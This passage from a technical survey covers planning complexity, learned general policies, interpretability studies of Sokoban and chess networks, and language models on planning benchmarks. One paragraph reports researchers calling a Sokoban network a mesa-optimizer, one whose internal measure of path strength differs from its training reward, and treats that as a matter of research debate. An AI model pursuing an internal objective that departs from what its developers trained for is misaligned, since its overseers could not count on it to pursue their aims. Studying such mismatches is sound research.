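These results support the predictions about depth, but they come from only three training runs per network on simple tasks. Mao and colleagues did not train networks on Sokoban or any other domain where their method needs growing breadth. Depth may also not have to grow as quickly as it does in their networks. The doubling method for following a chain can handle a route of up to 64 roads in six rounds, although the network may then need to consider three cities at a time.

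The successful networks do not necessarily compare alternative plans. If a selection rule always identifies the right subgoal, extra layers only follow the subgoals further back.

### Short plans and simple actions

Many practical tasks have short plans, and parameterised complexity measures how much this helps. A planner can try every sequence of k actions, which takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but the exponent rises with k. With 900 actions and k = 10, there are about 3.5 × 10^29 sequences. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) × n^c, where n is the problem size. The function f may grow very quickly, but the exponent c does not depend on k.

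Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues (2013), in *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning*, worked out when finding a plan of at most k actions is tractable in this sense. They limited the number of preconditions and effects that each action may have:

| Effects per action | No preconditions | One or more preconditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Polynomial time | Probably not tractable |
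| 2 | Fixed-parameter tractable | Probably not tractable |
| 3 or more | Probably not tractable | Probably not tractable |

"Probably not tractable" means that the problem is complete for W[1] or W[2], two classes that theorists believe contain problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. If actions have no preconditions and one effect each, the planner takes one action for every goal fact that is not yet true. With two effects, an action that achieves one goal may undo another, and finding a plan of at most k actions is NP-complete, but the problem is still fixed-parameter tractable in k. If actions can have even one precondition, it is probably not.

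Aghighi and Bäckström showed in *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* that planning parameterized by total cost is W[2]-complete if every action costs a positive whole number. Planning parameterized by plan length is also W[2]-complete when preconditions and effects are not limited.

These restrictions are too crude to separate easy domains from hard ones. In Bylander's version of the blocks world, moving a block from one block to another has three preconditions and four effects, so the table would class the domain as probably not tractable. Yet the rule for settled blocks finds a plan for any number of blocks.

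## Policies learned for planning benchmarks

Even when a domain provably has a compact policy, researchers may not be able to find a good one. They test this by learning a policy from small instances and running it on larger ones. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) did so with policies that mark every decision where search may be necessary. Only 11 of the 43 policies they learned contain such a mark.

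### Ordinary rules and choose rules

Each policy is a list of rules that applies to instances of any size. A rule's condition refers to features of the state that take polynomial time to compute, such as the number of misplaced blocks or the length of the shortest path between two places. The policy also has registers, each holding an object in a certain role, such as the car that a ferry should carry next. They do the same job as the markers in Chapman's Blockhead program.

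An ordinary rule may allow several actions, or several objects for a register. All of them must keep the goal reachable, so the policy can take any of them without backtracking. A choose rule also puts an object into a register, but only one of the candidates has to keep the goal reachable. If the policy gets stuck, it returns to that choice and tries the next candidate.

In Peg Solitaire, a peg jumps over a neighbouring peg into an empty hole, and the peg it jumped over leaves the board. The goal is to end with a single peg in a given hole. The learned policy has five rules:

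1. If more than two pegs remain, choose a peg that can jump.
2. Choose a hole that it can jump to.
3. Make the jump.
4. End the move and return to rule 1.
5. If only two pegs remain, make a jump that lands in the goal hole.

Rules 1 and 2 are choose rules. Some legal jumps make the puzzle unsolvable, so an ordinary rule that allowed every legal jump would be wrong. To replace the choose rules with ordinary ones, the policy would need a feature that identifies those jumps, which amounts to deciding whether each resulting position is solvable.

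The choice depth of a run is the number of choices with at least two candidates. Good features reduce it. In Sokoban, for example, a policy can exclude pushes that would trap a box in a corner away from the storage squares. If only one push remains, that step needs no search.

### What the policies can cover

Before accepting a policy, a program checks that the policy cannot run forever. Roughly, every loop in the rules must change some feature in one direction and never back. In Peg Solitaire, that feature is the number of pegs minus two, which falls by one with each jump.

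Drexler and colleagues proved that this check also limits the length of a run. The policy's current mode determines which rules can apply next, and a run can never return to the same mode with the same feature values. The Peg Solitaire policy has five modes, and on a board with 33 holes the number of pegs minus two is between 0 and 30, so there are at most 155 combinations. A game that starts with 32 pegs takes 121 steps: 30 passes through the first four rules and one last jump. For any fixed policy, the number of combinations is polynomial in the number of objects.

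The search needs little memory because it stores only the current run, whereas most planners keep a list of visited states. Its running time can still be exponential, but only in the choice depth. With three candidates per choice, a choice depth of 5 allows 243 sequences of choices, and a choice depth of 30 allows about 2 × 10^14.

If a policy without choose rules solves every solvable instance in a class, then deciding whether a plan exists is in P for that class. As with the 3-SAT planning problems, running the policy gives the answer after a polynomial number of steps, each of which takes polynomial time. The same rules apply to instances of every size, so assuming P ≠ NP is enough to rule out such policies for NP-hard classes.

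Adding choose rules to a policy raises the upper bound on the complexity of plan existence from P to NP. Such a policy can solve every solvable instance of a class only if those instances have plans of polynomial length, which a program can check in polynomial time. If the choice depth stays below a constant k, plan existence is still in P, because n objects allow only about n^k sequences of choices. A policy whose choice depth grows with the instance may need exponential time before its first action, so it is no longer reactive.

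No policy of this kind can solve the Towers of Hanoi because the puzzle's plans are exponentially long, even though it has the simple rule described earlier. Such a policy also cannot solve every Sokoban instance unless NP equals PSPACE. Drexler and colleagues do not know whether every class with polynomial-length plans has a policy that passes their termination check.

### How a language model found the rules

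Two agents, both running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked on each domain. One proposed policies, and the other adjusted the settings of an instance generator, such as the number of boxes in a Sokoban warehouse, to find instances on which those policies failed. An instance counted only if an ordinary planner could solve it.

After the termination check, symbolic programs ran each policy on the training instances. They then tried to verify that every outcome of every ordinary rule led to the goal, and that every choose rule had at least one candidate that did. When a check failed, the first agent, which had been told to keep the choice depth small, received details such as the run that got stuck and revised the policy.

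Of the 32 policies without choose rules, 30 needed only one proposal, at a cost of $1.07 to $2.46. FreeCell, Snake (based on the video game), Mprime (deliveries with limited fuel) and the two versions of Sokoban needed 11 to 20 proposals, at a cost of $30 to $73 per policy. One of the Sokoban policies has 182 rules, 50 of which are choose rules.

### Results on larger instances

The tests used 900 instances from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and 990 from Autoscale, a collection of automatically generated benchmarks. In most domains, the training instances had no more than 65 objects, while the largest test instance had 19,615. Drexler and colleagues compared the policies with three planners. LAMA uses landmarks to guide its search, BFWS prioritises states that contain new combinations of facts, and Levitron comes from the 2023 competition. Each program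 had 30 minutes and about eight gigabytes of memory per instance.

| Test instances | Total | Learned policies | LAMA | BFWS | Levitron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy has no choose rules | 1,500 | 1,486 | 1,034 | 867 | 1,117 |
| Policy has choose rules | 390 | 223 | 234 | 247 | 281 |
| All | 1,890 | 1,709 | 1,268 | 1,114 | 1,398 |

The policies owe their lead entirely to the domains where they never backtrack. Their 14 failures there were all in Grid, where half of the test instances had more than 5,400 objects. In the domains with choose rules, all three planners solved more instances overall, but the results varied widely:

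| Domain | Total | Learned policy | LAMA | BFWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woodworking | 30 | 30 | 14 | 5 |
| Mprime | 30 | 27 | 9 | 12 |
| Snake | 30 | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Tetris | 30 | 26 | 19 | 26 |
| Agricola | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Peg Solitaire | 30 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Sokoban (2023 competition) | 90 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Termes | 30 | 6 | 22 | 12 |
| FreeCell | 30 | 10 | 28 | 30 |
| Nomystery | 30 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
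| Sokoban (Autoscale) | 30 | 3 | 22 | 24 |

The learned policies are at a disadvantage partly because they try candidates in an arbitrary order, while the planners estimate which states are most promising. They can also repeat a failed search when they reach the same choice by another route. A version that recorded the choices it had already explored solved all 30 Peg Solitaire instances and five Nomystery instances instead of one, but still only three in the Autoscale version of Sokoban.

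Drexler and colleagues ran the learning process once per domain, so a bad result may reflect a bad policy rather than a hard domain. In a separate experiment, they learned policies without the features that relate more than two objects, and the FreeCell policy solved 14 instances instead of 10 and the Snake policy 28 instead of 23.

The same experiment shows that a choose rule does not always indicate a hard domain. Without the richer features, the policies used choose rules in four more domains, including Rovers. All four are solvable in polynomial time, but the policies used search to make up for what their features could not express.

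A large choice depth does not always mean a long search. The policy solved one Snake instance with a choice depth of 11,530. Even with only two candidates per choice, the number of possible sequences would have 3,471 digits, so the search must have tried only a tiny fraction of them before finding one that worked.

### Neural networks and other learned policies

Neural networks have also done well on the 900 competition instances. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks by reinforcement learning. Before each decision, a short search lists states the policy could reach, and the network picks one. The policy commits to that choice and never backtracks.

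The search is a version of IW(1) that needs less computation. IW(1) keeps a state only if it contains a new fact. This version splits most facts into simpler ones, so that "A is on B" becomes "A is on some block" and "some block is on B". For 488 blocks, this reduces the number of facts about which block is on which from about 238,000 to 976.

These networks solved 668 of the 900 instances, while LAMA solved 586 with a limit of one hour and 90 gigabytes. The same type of network solved 529 with ordinary IW(1), and a network that chose single actions without looking ahead solved 519. The figures somewhat favor the networks because Aichmüller and colleagues tested five trained versions in each domain and reported the best result.

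The networks solved only 13 of the 90 Sokoban instances with the lookahead search that needs less computation, compared with 14 without lookahead. In Floortile, where robots paint patterns on a floor and can trap themselves, the networks solved none of the 90. Yet the policy that Drexler and colleagues learned for Floortile solves all 90 without backtracking, so the complexity theorems cannot explain the networks' failure. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute it to training, because the network rarely learned from failed attempts in Floortile how to avoid dead ends.

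The number of possible actions is another difficulty in Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches. The largest instances allow tens of millions of actions in a single state, and listing them can take ten minutes. The networks, which choose from such a list, solved 64 of the 90 instances, while the rule-based policy, which selects objects by their roles, solved all 90.

In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, work first presented in 2023, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) identified a conflict between training for shortest plans and solving instances of every size. Reinforcement learning favours shortest plans when every action has the same cost, but in the blocks world no fast policy can always follow a shortest plan unless P = NP. They dealt with this by changing the costs.

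*Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) describes a method that learns rules from example plans. It found policies for 20 of 34 domains, and in 14 of those 20 it needed only one plan. Three of the failures were timeouts, and in the other 11 domains the available features could not express a policy. For Sokoban with one box on a seven-by-seven grid, the method needed 50 rules to solve eight instances, which Bonet and Geffner regard as severe overfitting.

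The planner MOOSE applies goal regression to example plans and turns the results into general rules. In *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression*, Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained it five times on each of 12 domains, four of them numeric. The resulting policies solved every test instance, except that two of the five Logistics policies each failed on one.

A language model can also write an ordinary program for a domain. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* by Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), the model first writes a strategy in pseudocode and corrects it on small instances, then turns it into Python. With the best of four models, the programs solved an average of 82% of the test instances across 17 domains. In 14 domains, at least one of three attempts produced a program that solved every test instance.

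### What benchmarks can show

People chose the benchmark domains, so the share of policies that needed no choose rules (32 of 43) doesn't estimate how many practical tasks need no search. Chen and colleagues deliberately picked domains where finding a plan is easy and finding a shortest one is hard, and removed route-finding from two of them. These benchmarks use the simple version of the lift domain Miconic, not the full version, which is NP-hard. The mix of domains also determines which method ranks highest. On only the 390 instances from domains with choose rules, all three planners would have ranked above the learned policies.

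Many competition problems also have goals that barely interfere with one another. Chen and colleagues tested this on 38 domains by taking the goals in random order and following a shortest plan for each in turn, without protecting the goals already achieved. This procedure finished within its time and memory limits on 1,184 problems, and in 590 of them all the goals were true at the end. In 13 domains, it succeeded every time it finished. Goals may interfere more in the problems where it ran out of time.

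Instance generators can make a domain easier than its description suggests. Stein and colleagues point out that the goals in Logistics always concern packages and never specify where a truck should end up. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the end, and each spanner works only once. The generator always supplies enough spanners, so picking up every one is sufficient. The general planner LAMA nevertheless solved only 30 of the 90 Spanner instances in the comparison by Drexler and colleagues, so even instances that a general planner fails to solve can have a very simple policy. Both agents in that study could read the generator's source code, and their policies could rely on such regularities.

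A language model's training data may include published solutions for famous domains. This makes it harder to judge how well the model would do on unfamiliar ones, although memorization does not make a policy any less compact. Stein and colleagues therefore also tested their method on disguised domains that were not in the models' training data, and it still performed well.

A policy that solves a finite set of instances may not solve the whole class. Bonet and Geffner's policy for Childsnack solved all its training instances but only 41.7% of a set of larger ones. The Nomystery policy provably solves 326 training instances but solved only one of the 30 test instances within the time limit.

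For some domains, a computer-checked proof can now show that a program solves every valid instance. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* by Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for each of 13 domains in the proof language Lean, then tried to write such a proof. It succeeded for 12 of them, in less than an hour each. It could not complete a proof for the Transport program, although that program solved all the easy and medium test instances from the 2023 competition.

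People still had to define which instances are valid. In Spanner, a valid instance must have a path without loops and at least as many spanners as nuts. Stein, Jain and colleagues left out two domains because the conditions for solvability were hard to state, and a third, Beluga, because language models had struggled to find a general program for it. The 13 domains they kept include none where Drexler and colleagues' policies needed choose rules.

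The theorem the model has to prove requires correctness but not speed, so an exhaustive planner would satisfy it too. A similar proof could therefore exist for a program that solves every solvable FreeCell game, with decks of any size. But if P ≠ NP, that program would take more than polynomial time on some games.

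## Trained networks with and without extra computation

Neural networks play Sokoban and chess well, and language models now solve planning problems that they could not solve a few years ago. Researchers have measured how these systems perform with more or less run-time computation and have looked inside some of them for signs of search.

Experiments with trained networks show how well the compact policies found by training perform in practice, how much extra computation improves them, and whether the networks use some of that computation to search. They cannot confirm or refute the complexity theorems, because they sample only a limited range of problem sizes. A network that solves every sampled problem may fail on others, and one that fails may need better training.

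### Sokoban with waiting time

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), a team at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train networks to play Sokoban without giving them the rules or a planning program. Each level has four boxes in an eight-by-eight area inside its outer wall. The networks received a reward for each box on a storage square, a larger reward for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step.

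The best all-round design was a recurrent network whose memory persists from one action to the next. The memory holds a list of numbers for each square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers using the current numbers for that square and its neighbours and a summary of the whole board, with the same weights for every square. Before each action, the network runs its three layers in sequence three times, for a total of nine layers of computation.

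After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels from the same generator. A feedforward network, which keeps no memory between actions, solved 96%. An earlier design that simulated future moves with a learned model of the game solved 84%.

To test the effect of run-time computation, Guez and colleagues made the trained network wait up to ten steps before its first move. The board stayed the same during these steps, and the network could only update its memory. Waiting raised its success rate by about 5% on medium levels, defined as those a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts.

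On the hardest levels, a larger recurrent network solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A conventional tree search guided by a small network solved 94% but took ten hours, more than 12 times as long.

Researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI repeated the training with 900,000 levels and two billion steps, and published their networks for others to study. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report these success rates:

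| Network | Parameters | Ordinary levels | Medium levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent | 1.29 million | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Feedforward | 3.07 million | 97.9% | 59.4% |

Both networks are compact policies, because the player and four boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways in a single level with no inner walls, and the same 1.29 million parameters are used for every level. The recurrent network also does better than a feedforward network with more than twice as many parameters, although the two differ in more than memory.

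Six waiting steps raised the recurrent network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, a modest gain for a sevenfold increase in computation before the first move, from nine layers to 63. With more than 16 waiting steps, the success rate fell slightly. Waiting helped largely by preventing hasty moves. In levels that the network solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a storage square about four steps too early without waiting, which could make the rest of the level unsolvable.

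The network had also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles in medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. Six waiting steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the network usually made the same moves afterward as before. Bäckström and Jonsson's program for reversible domains similarly wastes actions to gain planning time.

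### Plans inside the Sokoban networks

A gain from waiting shows that run-time computation helps, but not that the computation is a search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans in the memory of a recurrent network of the same design. It used probes, which are very simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off that square. Another predicted the side from which the player would next step onto it.

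The probes did far better with the network's memory as input than with the picture of the board. Combined across all the squares, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to storage squares. Waiting for five steps gave the network 15 additional rounds of computation, over which the predictions became steadily more accurate. In some levels, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the storage squares at the same time. In others, a direct but impossible route appeared first and a longer one replaced it.

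A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the network's memory. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. Adding these patterns in the last layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 28% and 4% for random patterns of similar strength.

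They also examined the network every million steps early in training. It began to benefit from waiting around when the probes began to find good plans in its memory.

In the FAR.AI network, a similar probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. The feedforward network also contained plans, which improved from the early to the middle layers within a single pass but did not improve with further steps. A network can therefore form a plan with a small, fixed amount of computation, although this one's plans were worse than the recurrent network's.

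A network can represent a plan without having searched for one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the recurrent network did not do this. They had found no internal score for whole plans, and the number of waiting steps a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

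The team's next study traced how the weights build the plan. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the process has four parts:

1. The network marks squares next to boxes and storage squares with possible directions of movement.
2. It extends these marks into paths, a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the storage squares. It turns a corner mainly when it cannot go straight on.
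3. Obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path and can spread back along it. This erases the last part of a path that leads nowhere, and another path can then take its place.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

To test the last part, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes appeared at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

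They also erased the long-term contents of selected parts of the memory at every step. Erasing the 59 parts that hold paths reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path-holding parts still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of parts erased does not explain the difference. Making the weights for extending paths 1.4 times stronger enabled the network to solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on levels of ten by ten.

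This changes the 2024 conclusion, at least partly. The network does search internally, by generating and comparing possible future movements before it acts, but it seems to compare them square by square instead of scoring each complete plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger's sense. Their evidence is that the strength of a path acts as an internal measure of value that differs from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the strength of a path does not depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The difference between the internal measure and the reward is harmless in Sokoban, and it is debatable whether such a local measure amounts to an objective.

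The search also has a limited range. On a series of zigzag levels, the original network, with a replacement output stage that accepts any board size, solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares but none from 16 by 16 upwards, however much extra time it had to compute. These levels require a long route but few difficult choices, so the failure is better evidence of the network's limited ability to maintain long paths than of Sokoban's worst-case complexity.

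### Chess without explicit search

Chess engines normally combine a quick evaluation of positions with a search through possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a transformer could play without search. They took positions from ten million online games and had the engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Producing these estimates on a single processor would have taken more than 24 years.

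A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. To choose a move, it evaluates every legal move separately and picks the one with the highest value. Stockfish's search takes place before training, and the network stores a compressed approximation of its results.

The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs and tested them on 10,000 puzzles.

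| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, position evaluation only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, position evaluation only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

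The rows for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero best indicate what search adds, since each program uses its own networks with and without it. Search raises AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440, which means Leela with search should take about 93% of the points against its evaluation network alone. On puzzles, search helps Leela much less than it helps AlphaZero, so a better network leaves less for search to correct.

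Chess masters who studied the transformer's games found that a single tactical mistake explained most of its losses to programs. In one game, it captured a pawn on the edge of the board with its bishop, then lost the bishop after a simple pawn move in reply. A search a few moves deep would normally reveal the loss.

The network also had trouble finishing winning games. In Stockfish's data, every move that leads to a forced checkmate had the same value, 100%, so the network might begin one winning plan and then switch to another on its next turn. The policy in Jonsson and colleagues' door and lamp example fails for the same reason. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the best moves when all of them were clearly winning, so the results are not entirely free of search.

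Another weakness was that the network's input contained only the current position. The network therefore could not detect whether a position had occurred before, which matters because a third occurrence allows a draw. No amount of search from the current position would supply this information.

The study also compared networks with about the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. On a smaller set of puzzles, the share solved was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Longer chains of computation help up to a point, even without more parameters.

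These results measure how well a compact policy with limited running time can approximate a search. They do not contradict any theorem, since chess has a fixed board. They also do not show whether the transformer does some searching within its layers.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess program Leela, with the program's usual search switched off. The version they used has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It receives one position and rates all the moves in a single pass, keeping separate internal values for each of the 64 squares.

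They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. A player has to foresee the third of these moves to see the point of the first.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered the strong network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker one. They ran the strong network on the original position, replaced the values for a single square with those from the changed position, and checked whether it still preferred the right move. Replacing the values for the square where the third move ends had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it would typically reduce a 50% probability for the right move to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the changed square itself, the most influential other square would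 reduce it only to about 37%.

One component of the network often carries information from the destination of the third move to that of the first. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights.

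This shows that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult positions that it gets right. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which a search would have to do. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) gives evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so varies greatly with the position.

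*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes puzzles on which a network's look-ahead works normally but other learned preferences override its result in choosing the move. An error by such a network may therefore come from how it weighs the results of its search rather than from a lack of computation.

### Language models on competition problems

A language model can vary its run-time computation far more than these networks, because it can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. Even so, such models were poor planners until recently. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), whose latest version includes models from 2026, found that this had changed.

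The test used 360 newly generated problems from eight domains of the 2023 planning competition. These are much larger than the problems in earlier tests of language models. The blocks world problems in PlanBench, a common benchmark, have at most five blocks, while the new ones have up to 477 and can require more than 1,000 actions. Each model received the formal description of each problem and had one attempt to write a complete plan without tools. A separate program checked every step. The planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

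A second version of the problems replaced all the names of objects, facts and actions with random strings. This makes no difference to a planner, but a model can no longer guess what an action does from a word such as "stack". The table compares Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three planners tested.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
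| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks world | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The model's results follow the complexity of the domains only loosely. It does best in Spanner and Childsnack, where simple repetitive routines are enough, and is weaker in Sokoban, which has irreversible moves and no known simple rule. But the planner is well ahead of it in Rovers and the simple version of Miconic, which also have compact policies.

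Gemini's reasoning is partly visible, and Corrêa and colleagues saw in it a mixture of general problem-solving and domain-specific methods. In the blocks world, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal stacks from the bottom up. This is a reactive policy that involves no search, and the model carried it out in writing. A correct plan with hundreds of steps can therefore be evidence of a long computation without being evidence that the model compared alternatives.

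Familiarity with the domains may have helped Gemini. Even with random names, it regularly recognised Sokoban, Floortile, Transport and the blocks world from their structure. But it never recognised the other four domains, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with the normal ones.

The random names also made the model write considerably more reasoning, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words). Generating that many tokens takes tens of thousands of passes through the network.

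Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. With random names, GPT-4.1 solved none and GPT-5 solved 152. GPT-5 writes long reasoning before it answers and GPT-4.1 does not, which probably explains much of the difference between them. But their training also differs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of run-time computation.

### Towers of Hanoi and "The Illusion of Thinking"

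*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, compared short and long reasoning more directly. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 against the closely related DeepSeek-V3, which answers more directly. The tasks were four puzzles that can be made larger step by step: the Towers of Hanoi, the blocks world, a game of swapping checkers, and a river crossing.

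On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used far fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model failed completely. As the reasoning models approached this point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their token limit. Including a correct procedure for the Towers of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference.

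Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning. The Towers of Hanoi is a poor test of such a limit because, although its plans are long, the simple rule described earlier gives each move without search. The study's results also show that plan length is a bad measure of difficulty. Claude almost always solved the puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river crossing that takes 11.

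Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that he wrote with the help of a Claude model and later described as a joke. It still made two serious objections. One is that the models had to write out every move. With 15 discs, the solution has 32,767 moves, which is more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, and the models were limited to 64,000. Lawsen instead tested whether models could produce a compact policy by asking for a program that prints the moves, and several wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

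The other objection concerns the river crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross under restrictions on who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, but the study included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures.

The token limit cannot explain all the failures with the Towers of Hanoi. The models' accuracy collapsed at about ten discs, where the 1,023 moves would take only about 10,000 tokens. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and the models still had difficulty at around eight discs. But the models solved solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs.

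A small error rate is enough to produce such a collapse. A model that gets each move right with a probability of 99.9% would have a 77% chance of making all 255 moves for eight discs correctly and a 36% chance of making all 1,023 moves for ten. For 15 discs, the chance would be less than one in 100 trillion. The model's accuracy per move would be the same in every case, but a test that accepts only perfect plans would show a sudden failure.

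Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that reliability was indeed the main obstacle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a small model without long reasoning, and for each move they gave it only the current arrangement, the previous move and a short rule. They repeated the call until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes.

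This system is a reactive policy with a very small memory. The repeated calls use additional run-time computation to remove errors, not to explore future moves. The prompt supplied the rule, so the experiment does not show that the model could have found it. The method also would not help with a 3-SAT planning problem, because we know of no short rule for it to put in the prompt.
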